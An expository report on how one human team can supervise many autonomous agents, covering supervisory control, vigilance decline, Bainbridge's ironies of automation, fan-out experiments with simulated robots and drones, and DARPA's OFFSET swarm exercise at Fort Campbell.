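# Overseeing a fleet of autonomous agents with one human team

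## What it means for one team to supervise a fleet of agents

An autonomous agent is a machine or program, such as a car, a drone, a warehouse robot, or an AI program that writes and runs software, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. For most of their history, each agent had at least one person overseeing it. Operators now want a single team to oversee dozens, hundreds or thousands of agents and intervene only in exceptions, which are cases flagged by the agent itself, monitoring software or a spot check. This is usually called exception-based intervention or management by exception. Operators want to work this way because an agent that needs a full-time attendant saves little labour.

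A company that tests a self-driving car puts a safety driver behind the wheel, whose only job is to watch that vehicle and take over if it makes a mistake. Drones started with even more people per machine. *Teams*, a chapter of an online survey of research on people and robots, gives the typical crew of an unmanned aircraft as at least two people: a pilot for navigation and control, and a sensor operator for the cameras and other payload. Robin Murphy, who studies rescue robots, argued that each one also needs at least two operators, and field trials strongly supported her. An AI coding assistant in its most cautious setting also needs a person's attention, because it waits for its user's approval before each command.

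Researchers long asked how many robots one person can manage, a number they call fan-out and have tried to measure in the laboratory. *Teams* reports that some came to prefer asking how many people a given number of robots needs, if people can hand robots over to one another and the robots can take on more or less of the work themselves. Anyone staffing a fleet faces this second question.

### Approving, watching, and seeing only exceptions

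When a person must approve each action before it runs, the system is as safe as that person's judgement of each request, but it scales badly. An agent that proposes one command a minute requires 60 decisions an hour. Fifty such agents require 3,000, or one every 1.2 seconds. Well before that point, people begin to approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

When a person supervises by watching and interrupting, as the safety driver does, the agent acts without asking permission and continues unless the person steps in. This removes the queue of requests, but it works only if the person is looking at the right agent at the right moment, understands what is going wrong, and still has time to stop it.

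Under exception-based intervention, the person never looks at most agents. Staffing then grows with the number of exceptions rather than the number of actions, which makes very large fleets conceivable. But any action that isn't flagged goes ahead unseen. In practice, operators mix the arrangements. For example, a coding agent may run tests freely but have to ask before it deletes a database.

So a lot depends on how a person learns that a case needs attention. The simplest way is for the agent to ask for help. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls the rules for this escalation policies, which have to balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of an irreversible mistake. Foster adds that the agent may itself have to reason about whether to escalate. Relying on the agent's judgment is a weakness, because an agent that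 is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help.

A monitor is software that watches agents and decides which cases a person should see. It can catch trouble that the agent has not recognised, but it also misses some dangerous cases and flags some harmless ones. Its recall is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Adjusting a monitor to raise its recall usually raises its false alarm rate too, which adds to the team's workload.

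People can also review a random sample of the unflagged cases. Checking one action in a hundred will catch only about one bad action in a hundred, often after the damage is done, but it helps the team estimate how many bad actions go unflagged. Without sampling, a team whose agents never ask for human input and whose monitor never raises an alert cannot tell whether the fleet is safe or the monitor is missing problems.

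### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues had been working on supervisory control since the 1960s. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report on a workshop of nine experts, defines it as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The term comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff.

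The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: plan what the computer should do, instruct it, monitor how it carries out the instructions, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy already describe one supervisor's computer "fanning out" to many lower-level controllers, and call this a proven principle of organisation. But the steps do not all scale equally well. One instruction can go to a thousand agents as easily as to one, whereas the work of monitoring grows with every agent added, and a person who intervenes can usually deal with only one agent at a time.

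The supervisor also cannot know everything that happens in such a system. Sheridan and Hennessy attribute this to the system's complexity and the partial independence of its parts. They conclude that the computer should present the information needed for a decision and no more, in the clearest form, alert the supervisor to conditions that may require attention, and suggest what to do. They also note that hiding each layer's details from the layer above is efficient in normal operation but makes it hard for the supervisor to find out what state the system is in when something breaks.

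The refineries and autopilots that this work grew out of follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand. Foster argues that today's AI agents instead work out what to do as they run, based on a goal and what they observe. This makes monitoring harder, since nobody has written down in advance what normal behaviour looks like. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a small separate mechanism such as a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), so a forbidden action cannot take effect whatever the agent proposes. His paper sets out a research agenda and tests none of this, but the division of labour is sensible, because people supervising hundreds of agents should not be the only barrier against an action that a simple mechanism could block.

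### The decline of attention in long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer a watch lasted. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, which imitated the radar task, subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and had to report its occasional double steps. According to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and kept falling more gradually for the rest of the session.

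Later experimenters found the same decline so regularly that they named it the vigilance decrement. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that people detect signals less accurately when signals are rare and when harmless background events come faster. A person watching hundreds of well-behaved agents on a wall of screens faces both conditions.

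The evidence on watching several sources at once is less consistent. Jerison gave observers three displays and found that performance fell from the first signal. Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though their observers missed many signals throughout. Some mental demand seems to hold off the decline, but Loeb and his coworkers found that the decline returned once demand rose above a fairly low level. Most of these tasks involved flashes, tones or moving pointers, so their exact figures will not apply to someone reading the logs of software agents. But they give no reason to expect that person to stay alert through an eight-hour shift.

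The right remedy depends on the cause of the decline. In many experiments, observers had become more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were, but their senses had not dulled. Their false alarms dropped along with their correct detections. A supervisor who has watched ten thousand harmless actions may reasonably want stronger evidence before interrupting the next one. Rest breaks will do little about that, but practice may do more. Subjects who first trained with frequent signals performed better afterward, even when signals became rare.

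### Over-trust and the loss of situation awareness

How closely people check a machine depends on how trustworthy they think it is, and they can misjudge this in either direction. Sheridan and Hennessy write that an operator with too little trust spends time checking low-level functions and may end up doing the job by hand. As an example of too much trust, they cite a study by Wood in which relative novices could do a task themselves or hand it to a computer algorithm. Some chose the computer even though readily available evidence showed that they did the task better and faster themselves.

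Bainbridge observes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers used to make operators log the readings by hand to counter this, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also thinks that staging extra failures to keep operators alert makes them stop trusting the system. Drills might avoid this problem if the team can recognise them as drills afterwards.

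In a fleet, the supervisor's trust also rests on an unrepresentative sample. Someone who sees only exceptions misses the ordinary successes and the failures that nobody flagged, and so could underestimate the agents or overestimate the monitor.

A supervisor also needs situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what an agent is doing and what will happen next. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. An operator who must suddenly take over from automatic control hasn't had that time and must act on minimal information. Plant operators also worked with the same plant every day, while a fleet supervisor may get a different agent with each exception, in a situation never seen before. The display therefore has to give the supervisor within seconds the understanding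 that those operators took 15 minutes or more to build up.

How much this matters depends on the time available. Bainbridge bases the choice between automatic and manual shutdown on how fast the failure develops and how much stopping costs. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. Where the process can run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening, a person can handle the shutdown. Where failure comes within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A delivery robot can stop on the pavement and a program can pause, so each has a safe fallback, a state it can reach without human help and in which delay does little harm. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a slow human reply is far more dangerous.

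### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's central argument is about the work that remains after automation. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest cases. Meanwhile, the operator loses practice. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

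Knowledge also fades when people don't use it. The first supervisors of an automated plant had run it by hand, and Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated systems of her day depended on those skills, which later generations would not have. Programmers who supervise coding agents could also lose their skills if they review code for years and seldom write any.

She sees a further difficulty in asking people to check decisions that a computer makes better or faster than they do, a job she calls "very boring but very responsible". They cannot follow the computer's rules in real time, so they can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard people should use to judge its decisions.

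Her remedies include a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from cases and earlier studies, mostly about process plants, and part of its argument changes for a fleet. Bainbridge allows that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice during normal work. If each of 1,000 agents needs help once a month, the team still handles more than 30 cases a day, and its members will become good at the common ones. Lack of practice remains a problem for uncommon cases, such as a failure that no one on the team has met or one that affects many agents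 at once, because handling routine requests does little to prepare the team for them.

### What a headline ratio leaves out

Companies tend to describe their supervision with a single figure. Waymo, for example, cites about 70 people for 3,000 robotaxis. The figure that matters for safety is the operator-to-agent ratio, which is the number of people on duty divided by the number of agents running at that moment. Fleet size and total staff are poor substitutes because they include idle agents and off-duty people.

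A hypothetical company with 1,000 delivery robots and 100 remote supervisors could advertise one supervisor for every ten robots. But each supervisor works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so with round-the-clock cover only about 24 are on duty at a time, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. If 600 robots are out at the evening peak, each supervisor has 25. At four in the morning, with 100 robots out and the same number of staff, each has about four. The advertised ratio overstates the load by counting parked robots and understates it by counting off-duty supervisors, and an outsider cannot tell from the ratio alone which error is larger.

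Fleet size has almost no meaning for AI programs, because software can start a hundred copies of an agent in a minute and end them an hour later. A monthly total of agents is almost useless for estimating how many ran at the busiest moment.

Even the correct ratio does not show how busy the team is. Suppose each of the 600 robots needs help once every ten hours and each request takes three minutes. Handling the requests then takes three people's full time, which a shift of 24 can easily cover. If each robot needs help once an hour, the work takes thirty people, and the same shift falls behind from the start. These figures hold only if requests arrive evenly, but a power cut or a faulty software update can leave hundreds of robots needing help in the same minute.

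## Laboratory experiments on how many vehicles one operator can handle

How often a vehicle needs help and how long each request takes also limit how many vehicles one person can manage. In the early 2000s, researchers in human-robot interaction wrote an equation for this limit, called fan-out, and tested it with volunteers who directed simulated robots and drones. In most of these experiments, one person could use only a handful effectively at once.

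### The fan-out equation

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich base their estimate on two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot after turning to it. They call this interaction effort, because most of the work is mental and nobody can time it exactly.

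An operator who has just finished with one vehicle has NT seconds before it needs attention again. Every other vehicle takes IT seconds, so NT/IT of them fit into that period. Adding the first vehicle gives the fan-out, FO:

FO = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle runs for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can handle ten vehicles.

Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the total to 19. With 30 seconds per interaction, one person could handle 100 vehicles only if each ran for 49.5 minutes between requests. A later field exercise by DARPA, the US defence research agency, involved that many vehicles. But a longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that takes its instructions as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but the instructions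 could take so much effort to write that the operator has less free time than before. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but the robot usually gets less done.

Ten vehicles would also keep the operator busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, seven vehicles would keep the operator busy 70 percent of the time.

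The number of robots one operator can handle also depends on how well the robots must perform. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured how performance declines under neglect. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes and had to leave them for set periods to do arithmetic or guide a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 percent of their capacity. Robots that the students steered by joystick, or directed at each junction, had stopped or nearly stopped. A manager who accepts lower performance gets a longer neglect time and therefore a higher fan-out, so a claim that one person can run ten robots means little without the required level of performance.

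Crandall and colleagues repeated the measurement with eight students and a real robot in a condemned building. The waypoint method lost part of its advantage there, largely because the robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise. Neglect times measured in a simulator can therefore be too long.

### Counting the robots that are moving

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found neglect time hard to measure even in simulation. They first put a robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. Users actually left the robots alone for much shorter periods. Videotapes showed users redirecting a robot as soon as they saw a dead end ahead. Users also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to get around obstacles. A robot also often kept moving while its user was attending to it, and the researchers had no good way to measure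 this overlap.

They therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is FO = AT/IT. Activity time is related to neglect time by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also active. If the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and FO equals NT/IT + 1. If it stands still throughout, O is 0 and FO is one lower. In the example, the operator would still have ten vehicles, but only nine would be moving at any moment.

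A car is at the low end of the scale. The driver has to steer almost the whole time it is moving, so its activity time barely exceeds its interaction time and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out.

An experimenter can measure fan-out directly by adding robots until performance stops improving, but this takes many runs. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone was likely to need, and counted how many were active on average. The task was to find and touch ten targets in an unexplored maze. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots deflected off it and carried on, and planning robots worked out a route around whatever lay within sensor range. All three types had the same controls. Some early volunteers took their payment without trying hard, so the researchers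 had groups of eight race for prizes.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column is activity time divided by fan-out, because nobody could observe interaction time directly. If the equation holds, robots with identical controls should require the same effort. Olsen and Wood found no statistically significant difference among the three types, which supports the equation indirectly, but with only eight people in a race they could have missed a modest difference. A smaller display, which forced users to scroll, raised the computed effort by 25 to 46 percent.

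The effect of the surroundings is the more important result for anyone staffing a fleet. With fewer obstacles, the average fan-out for planning robots rose from 5.1 to 9.1, although their software and controls stayed the same. A company that bases its staffing on easy conditions could be badly short of people when conditions get worse.

Interaction time also seems to depend on the number of robots. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and the computed effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They suggest that people with fewer active robots spend less time checking them, choosing the next one and recalling what it was doing. If so, interaction times measured with a few robots are too short for a large team of them, and the equation will overestimate fan-out.

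### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

In the original equation, no vehicle ever waits for the operator. Cummings and Mitchell add three sources of delay:

- **Queueing:** the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Lost situation awareness:** the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help.
- **Reorientation:** the operator has turned to the vehicle but must still work out what it was doing and what has gone wrong.

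Reorientation is already part of interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure it separately, because a person's mouse movements do not reveal the moment of understanding. Their wait time, WT, therefore covers queueing and lost situation awareness:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the vehicles in the example wait 60 seconds each time, the result is 270/90 + 1, or four vehicles instead of ten.

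A wait of 60 seconds is plausible. Suppose that running times and interaction times vary randomly around their averages of 270 and 30 seconds, following exponential distributions. The standard queueing formula for one operator with ten vehicles then gives an average wait of about 60 seconds, even if the operator notices every request at once. With four vehicles, the average wait drops to about 11 seconds, and the equation then gives a team size of between seven and eight vehicles. The actual team size and the estimate agree at about six vehicles, with an average wait of 22 seconds. A wait measured with one team size is therefore a poor basis for choosing another team size.

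The equation also treats both kinds of waiting alike, although the operator's time is lost only when an idle operator overlooks a problem. While a vehicle queues, the operator is working on another one, and the equation has already counted that work as interaction time. Counting it again as waiting may make the estimate too low. Cummings and Mitchell present the estimate as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

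An experiment measured these delays while 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13.

Three people used each of four displays. The most basic one showed the schedule as a table, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods on the timeline and suggested changes. The most automated one used management by exception, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

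Unnoticed problems caused the most delay. The average delay from these was 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for the interactions themselves. Typically, an operator forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. These lapses in situation awareness accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one.

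For the busier session, Cummings and Mitchell calculated capacity with and without the waits. Including the waits lowered capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display, with the smallest drop under management by exception. Users of the display that suggested changes became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The researchers judged that these users could not effectively control even the four drones they had.

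These percentages come from the model, since everyone in the experiment supervised exactly four drones, and each is based on data from three people. The exception system was also narrower than those that fleet operators have in mind. The computer announced every weapon action in advance, and the experiment's operators still handled all route changes. This evidence does not justify cutting the planned capacity of a robotaxi service by 36 percent. More generally, automating the routine actions did not help people notice the unexpected ones.

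### Adding robots until performance levels off

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people direct teams of 2, 4, 6 or 8 simulated robots that fetched objects from an unknown maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for examining sensor images. After eight minutes the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside, and each lost robot cancelled out one collected object.

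The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more from deep inside the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four. Based on both results, the researchers put the best team size between four and six robots.

Operators dealt with each robot about as quickly in large teams as in small ones, but they got worse at choosing which robot to attend to, judged against a computed near-optimal choice. Neglect time, the period a robot runs without attention, was much longer in large teams. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with eight let the robots run to their goals, which were also farther away. Neglect time therefore depends on how busy the operator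 is as well as how capable the robot is, so a trial with a few closely watched robots will make them look more dependent on people than they need to be.

Crandall and Cummings then tested whether data from one team size could predict the best size. They tried four methods:

- **Average number of active robots:** this method of Olsen and Wood gave higher answers when the data came from larger teams. It reached about four with data from teams of eight.
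- **NT/IT + 1:** the answers rose in the same way. Data from teams of six and eight put the estimate in the right range.
- **The equation with wait time:** the answers were fairly consistent across team sizes but too low, as one would expect if it counts queueing twice.
- **A model of how each robot's performance rises with attention and falls with neglect:** it gave three with data from teams of two, four and eight, but five with data from teams of six.

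No method was consistently right. The researchers also built a simulation that included how operators chose among robots. Its predictions were reasonably accurate near the team size that supplied its data and less accurate farther away, especially when it extrapolated from two robots. A company that has tested five vehicles per person should be cautious about using such a calculation to justify fifty. Crandall and Cummings add that their numbers do not apply to real robots, which make errors about their own position that the simulated ones did not.

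The largest team one person can run may also be the wrong target. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs on a simulated search for explosives. When searching for bombs with six robots, a person working alone kept 3.47 robots active on average, compared with 2.19 for each member of a pair. Yet each lone operator found 5 bombs on average, and each pair found only about 7. The researchers attribute this limit to the task, which had only five buildings to search, so extra robots added little.

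In a harder version with 14 robots and both bombs and mines, members of pairs answered 42 percent more side questions from a "commander" than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort. Whetten and colleagues take this as a sign of spare capacity. The pairs had little useful work to spend it on in the experiment, but a fleet team would need it when several vehicles required help at once, and a team staffed at maximum fan-out has none.

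### Telling the operator which robot to help

If lost situation awareness causes most of the waiting, an obvious remedy is for the robots to report their own problems. The operator would then handle a queue of requests, and a computer could choose which robot comes next. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested both steps in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, using a simulated search for disaster victims. Participants had to spot victims on the robots' cameras, mark them on a map, and free robots that had got into trouble.

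In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, a panel that showed every robot in trouble, and a system that revealed one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order in which people fixed them should not have mattered, and both alarm systems should have worked equally well.

The full panel reduced the total time that failures went unattended to an average of 933 seconds, from 1,210 seconds without alarms. With one alarm at a time, the average was 1,120 seconds, which was not a statistically significant improvement on having no alarms. People with the full panel also turned to robots with a victim in view sooner than either of the other groups, but the alarms did not increase the number of victims found.

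In the second experiment, another 30 people supervised eight robots whose failures took different amounts of time to fix, so this time the order of repairs mattered in theory. If one job takes 20 seconds and another takes 100, the second job waits 20 seconds when the short one goes first and 100 when the long one does. Serving the shortest job first gets the most jobs done, so a system that revealed only the quickest repair should have beaten the full panel.

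Operators who chose for themselves which robot to help fixed 17.8 failures on average, compared with 17 under shortest-first and 15.7 under first-come, first-served. Only the difference between free choice and first-come, first-served was statistically significant. The directed operators missed fewer victims and reported less frustration, perhaps because they did not have to keep checking which robot to help. All groups again found about the same number of victims.

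Lewis and colleagues offer two explanations. An operator sent to an unfamiliar robot has to rebuild an understanding of its situation, which takes longer when someone else chooses the moment. Operators may also have had their own plans, which conflicted with the assigned order. Either would mean that interaction time depends on who chooses the next case, so a schedule that is ideal in theory can make the interactions themselves longer.

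Handling the shortest problems first would be a poor rule for many fleets in any case, because the most dangerous problem may take the longest to solve. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) point out in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that failing to attend to a high-priority task in time can be catastrophic in time-critical work. A fleet's queue has to account for how urgent each problem is as well as how long it takes to solve. These results also support showing operators the other waiting cases and letting them override the computer's choice.

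### What happens when the assumptions fail

The basic equation is for vehicles that work independently. Crandall and colleagues define independence strictly, to mean that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Their experiment with 24 people and three robots did not meet this definition, because any robot could collect any goal. In complicated mazes with less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than the model predicted. They had stationed the robots in different areas, used whichever was nearest to a new goal and ignored the rest.

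Dependence can also have the opposite effect and make the equation give far too many robots per operator. If two robots push a heavy box together, neither can carry on while the operator attends to the other. Each might have a neglect time of several minutes when working alone, but almost none as part of the pair. Robots that get in each other's way cause a similar error. Olsen and Wood at first started all their robots in one corner of the maze, but so few could get moving that they had to spread the robots around the edge.

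Vehicles also differ in how much help they need. Suppose one vehicle in the running example can work for only 60 seconds before it needs its 30 seconds of help. It takes up a third of the operator's time, which leaves room for six ordinary vehicles and makes a team of seven. The average neglect time in that team is 240 seconds, from which the equation would give a team of nine. When interaction times are equal, using the average neglect time always overestimates the team size, because the most demanding vehicles take up more time than the easy ones save.

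For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues propose checking that each vehicle can run unattended while the operator deals with all the others. The team of seven would fail this test, since six interactions take 180 seconds and the demanding vehicle can wait only 60. The team is workable if the operator returns to that vehicle after every two others, but this leaves almost no slack. Where several people share a mixed fleet, specialists might ease the problem. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, pairs in which one person took most of the mine-clearing robots tended to find more mines, though that result comes from at most 16 pairs.

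Finally, the original equation needs a known moment when neglect ends and interaction begins. That moment is clear when a robot has stopped against a wall, but it may not be when a drone is flying an outdated course. The time until someone notices the problem then adds to the vehicle's wait, and leaving it out makes the estimate of how many vehicles one operator can handle too high.

The experiments probably understate this delay for a mature fleet, where problems are much rarer. Cummings and Mitchell's operators faced an unexpected event every two to four minutes and still overlooked problems.

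## DARPA's field exercise with one commander and 100 robots

In November 2021, single commanders at the US Army's Fort Campbell directed swarms of 100 robots or more, according to the developers. In the laboratory, some operators could not keep up with four simulated drones. The Fort Campbell exercise was the last in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which DARPA had started in 2017 so that a small infantry unit could send up to 250 air and ground robots into a city. Most military robots still needed a soldier each, and Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, did not want hundreds of soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands", as Steinquest reported in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (2021).

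### The town, the missions and the robots

The exercise took place in a mock town about 305 metres across, with some 45 buildings as well as kerbs, trees and power lines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which someone was developing a weaponised contagion in the town, and the robots had to scout the area, isolate the target, raid it and hold the ground. The organisers put up 1,901 printed tags, which worked like QR codes and stood for enemies, bombs, civilians or pieces of intelligence. Some tags had Bluetooth transmitters that could "neutralise" a robot, halting its mission until a "medic" revived it.

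The contractors Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a swarm. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that Raytheon's team had 183 vehicles, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 small drones, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before someone had to change their batteries. Northrop brought 274 vehicles, including 19 fixed-wing aircraft. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that more than 300 vehicles took part when the two swarms operated together.

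The number of vehicles active at once under one person is harder to establish. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) reports up to 250 for Raytheon's team. That figure must include simulated vehicles, since the team owned only 183 real ones. The software mixed real and simulated vehicles freely, and the commander gave both the same orders.

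*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a study of Raytheon's team, provides the main evidence about the commanders. In the shifts measured, no commander working alone operated more than 93 real vehicles. On 16 November, for example, the team set out 91. The commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once, and the count reached 103 different vehicles only after the team added 30 simulated ones. Fewer than that were moving at once.

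Northrop's figure is higher. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 174 real robots at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They add that robots sometimes sat idle because hardware faults and gaps in the automation left the operator with no useful work to give them.

### Orders to groups

No commander could have steered this many vehicles, so the commander called plays, as a quarterback does in American football. The players already know what each play requires, and the leader only has to choose one and perhaps adjust it. The OFFSET teams' term for these plays was "tactics."

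One common play was to inspect a building. Raytheon's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, pointed at a building and selected the play. The play required four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. A program called the dispatcher picked the nearest free drones with the right cameras. Each drone then climbed to between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, descended beside the building to look for tags, and flew home. Before a mission, the team combined many plays into a plan, and the commander could start a whole phase of it with one signal.

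Northrop's operator drew on a map with a mouse. At the start of one run, the operator used nine plays and 14 sketched points, lines and areas to put every available robot to work. Three fixed-wing aircraft began scanning the town, quadcopters followed a minute later, and the ground robots set off along two routes a minute after that.

This changes the fan-out calculation because the operator spends time on each order rather than on each vehicle. Suppose a group needs attention no more often and for no longer than a single vehicle. The operator in the earlier example, who could handle ten vehicles, can then handle ten groups, which is 50 vehicles in groups of five or 200 in groups of 20. The equation still limits the number of groups, but in that case making them larger doesn't add to the operator's work.

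That holds only while no vehicle needs individual attention, so the designers made the robots handle common problems themselves. A drone with a low battery flew home, and another could take over its task. A neutralised drone also returned and landed. A blocked vehicle looked for a new route, and the commander stepped in only if it stayed blocked, for instance by ordering a drone to climb before it planned again. Each intervention brought back some of the per-vehicle interaction time that the plays had removed.

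Large orders could also create many blockages at once. Brown and Adams explain that satellite positioning was off by as much as five metres, while the vehicles were less than half a metre wide, and that DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. When dozens of drones took off together, they got in each other's way and had to hover while they replanned, which drained their batteries.

### How the researchers measured workload

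Adams and colleagues collected data from two commanders over twelve shifts. Eight shifts took place in the mock town. The other four were held in a hotel conference room because of rain, and used only simulated vehicles. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017, had helped develop the system, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week.

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of mental, auditory, speech and physical load. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these estimates with a figure for visual load into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the experimenter asked the commander to rate each kind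 of load, as well as stress and fatigue, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The scores are rough. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual load, although watching the display was a large part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The noise meter failed during every shift, so they replaced the missing readings with random values around the average. The neural networks came from an earlier laboratory task because nobody could build training data for missions that changed daily.

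These substitutions make the scores better evidence of when a commander's workload rose and fell than of how close it came to overload. The commanders never scored as underloaded, and one scored about 35 even while doing nothing but waiting for a colleague. During busy periods, the fixed visual figure may have kept the scores too low. Stress probably pushed them too high, because it raises the heart rate of someone standing still, which the algorithm counted as physical work.

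### What pushed the commanders into overload

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range. These scores occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken stretch of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The table shows the shifts in the mock town, with the two commanders labeled A and B. The vehicle counts come mostly from the briefings before each shift.

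| Shift | Commander | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | B | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | A | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | A | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | B | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | B | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | A | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | B | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
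| 18 November, afternoon | A and B (only A measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not rise with the size of the swarm. Commander B was overloaded more often with 27 vehicles than commander A was with 93. Commander A had the highest share of overload, 9.5 percent, in the hotel with 26 simulated vehicles. These results are consistent with plays making the number of vehicles less important, but two people and a dozen very different shifts are too few to separate the effect of swarm size from everything else.

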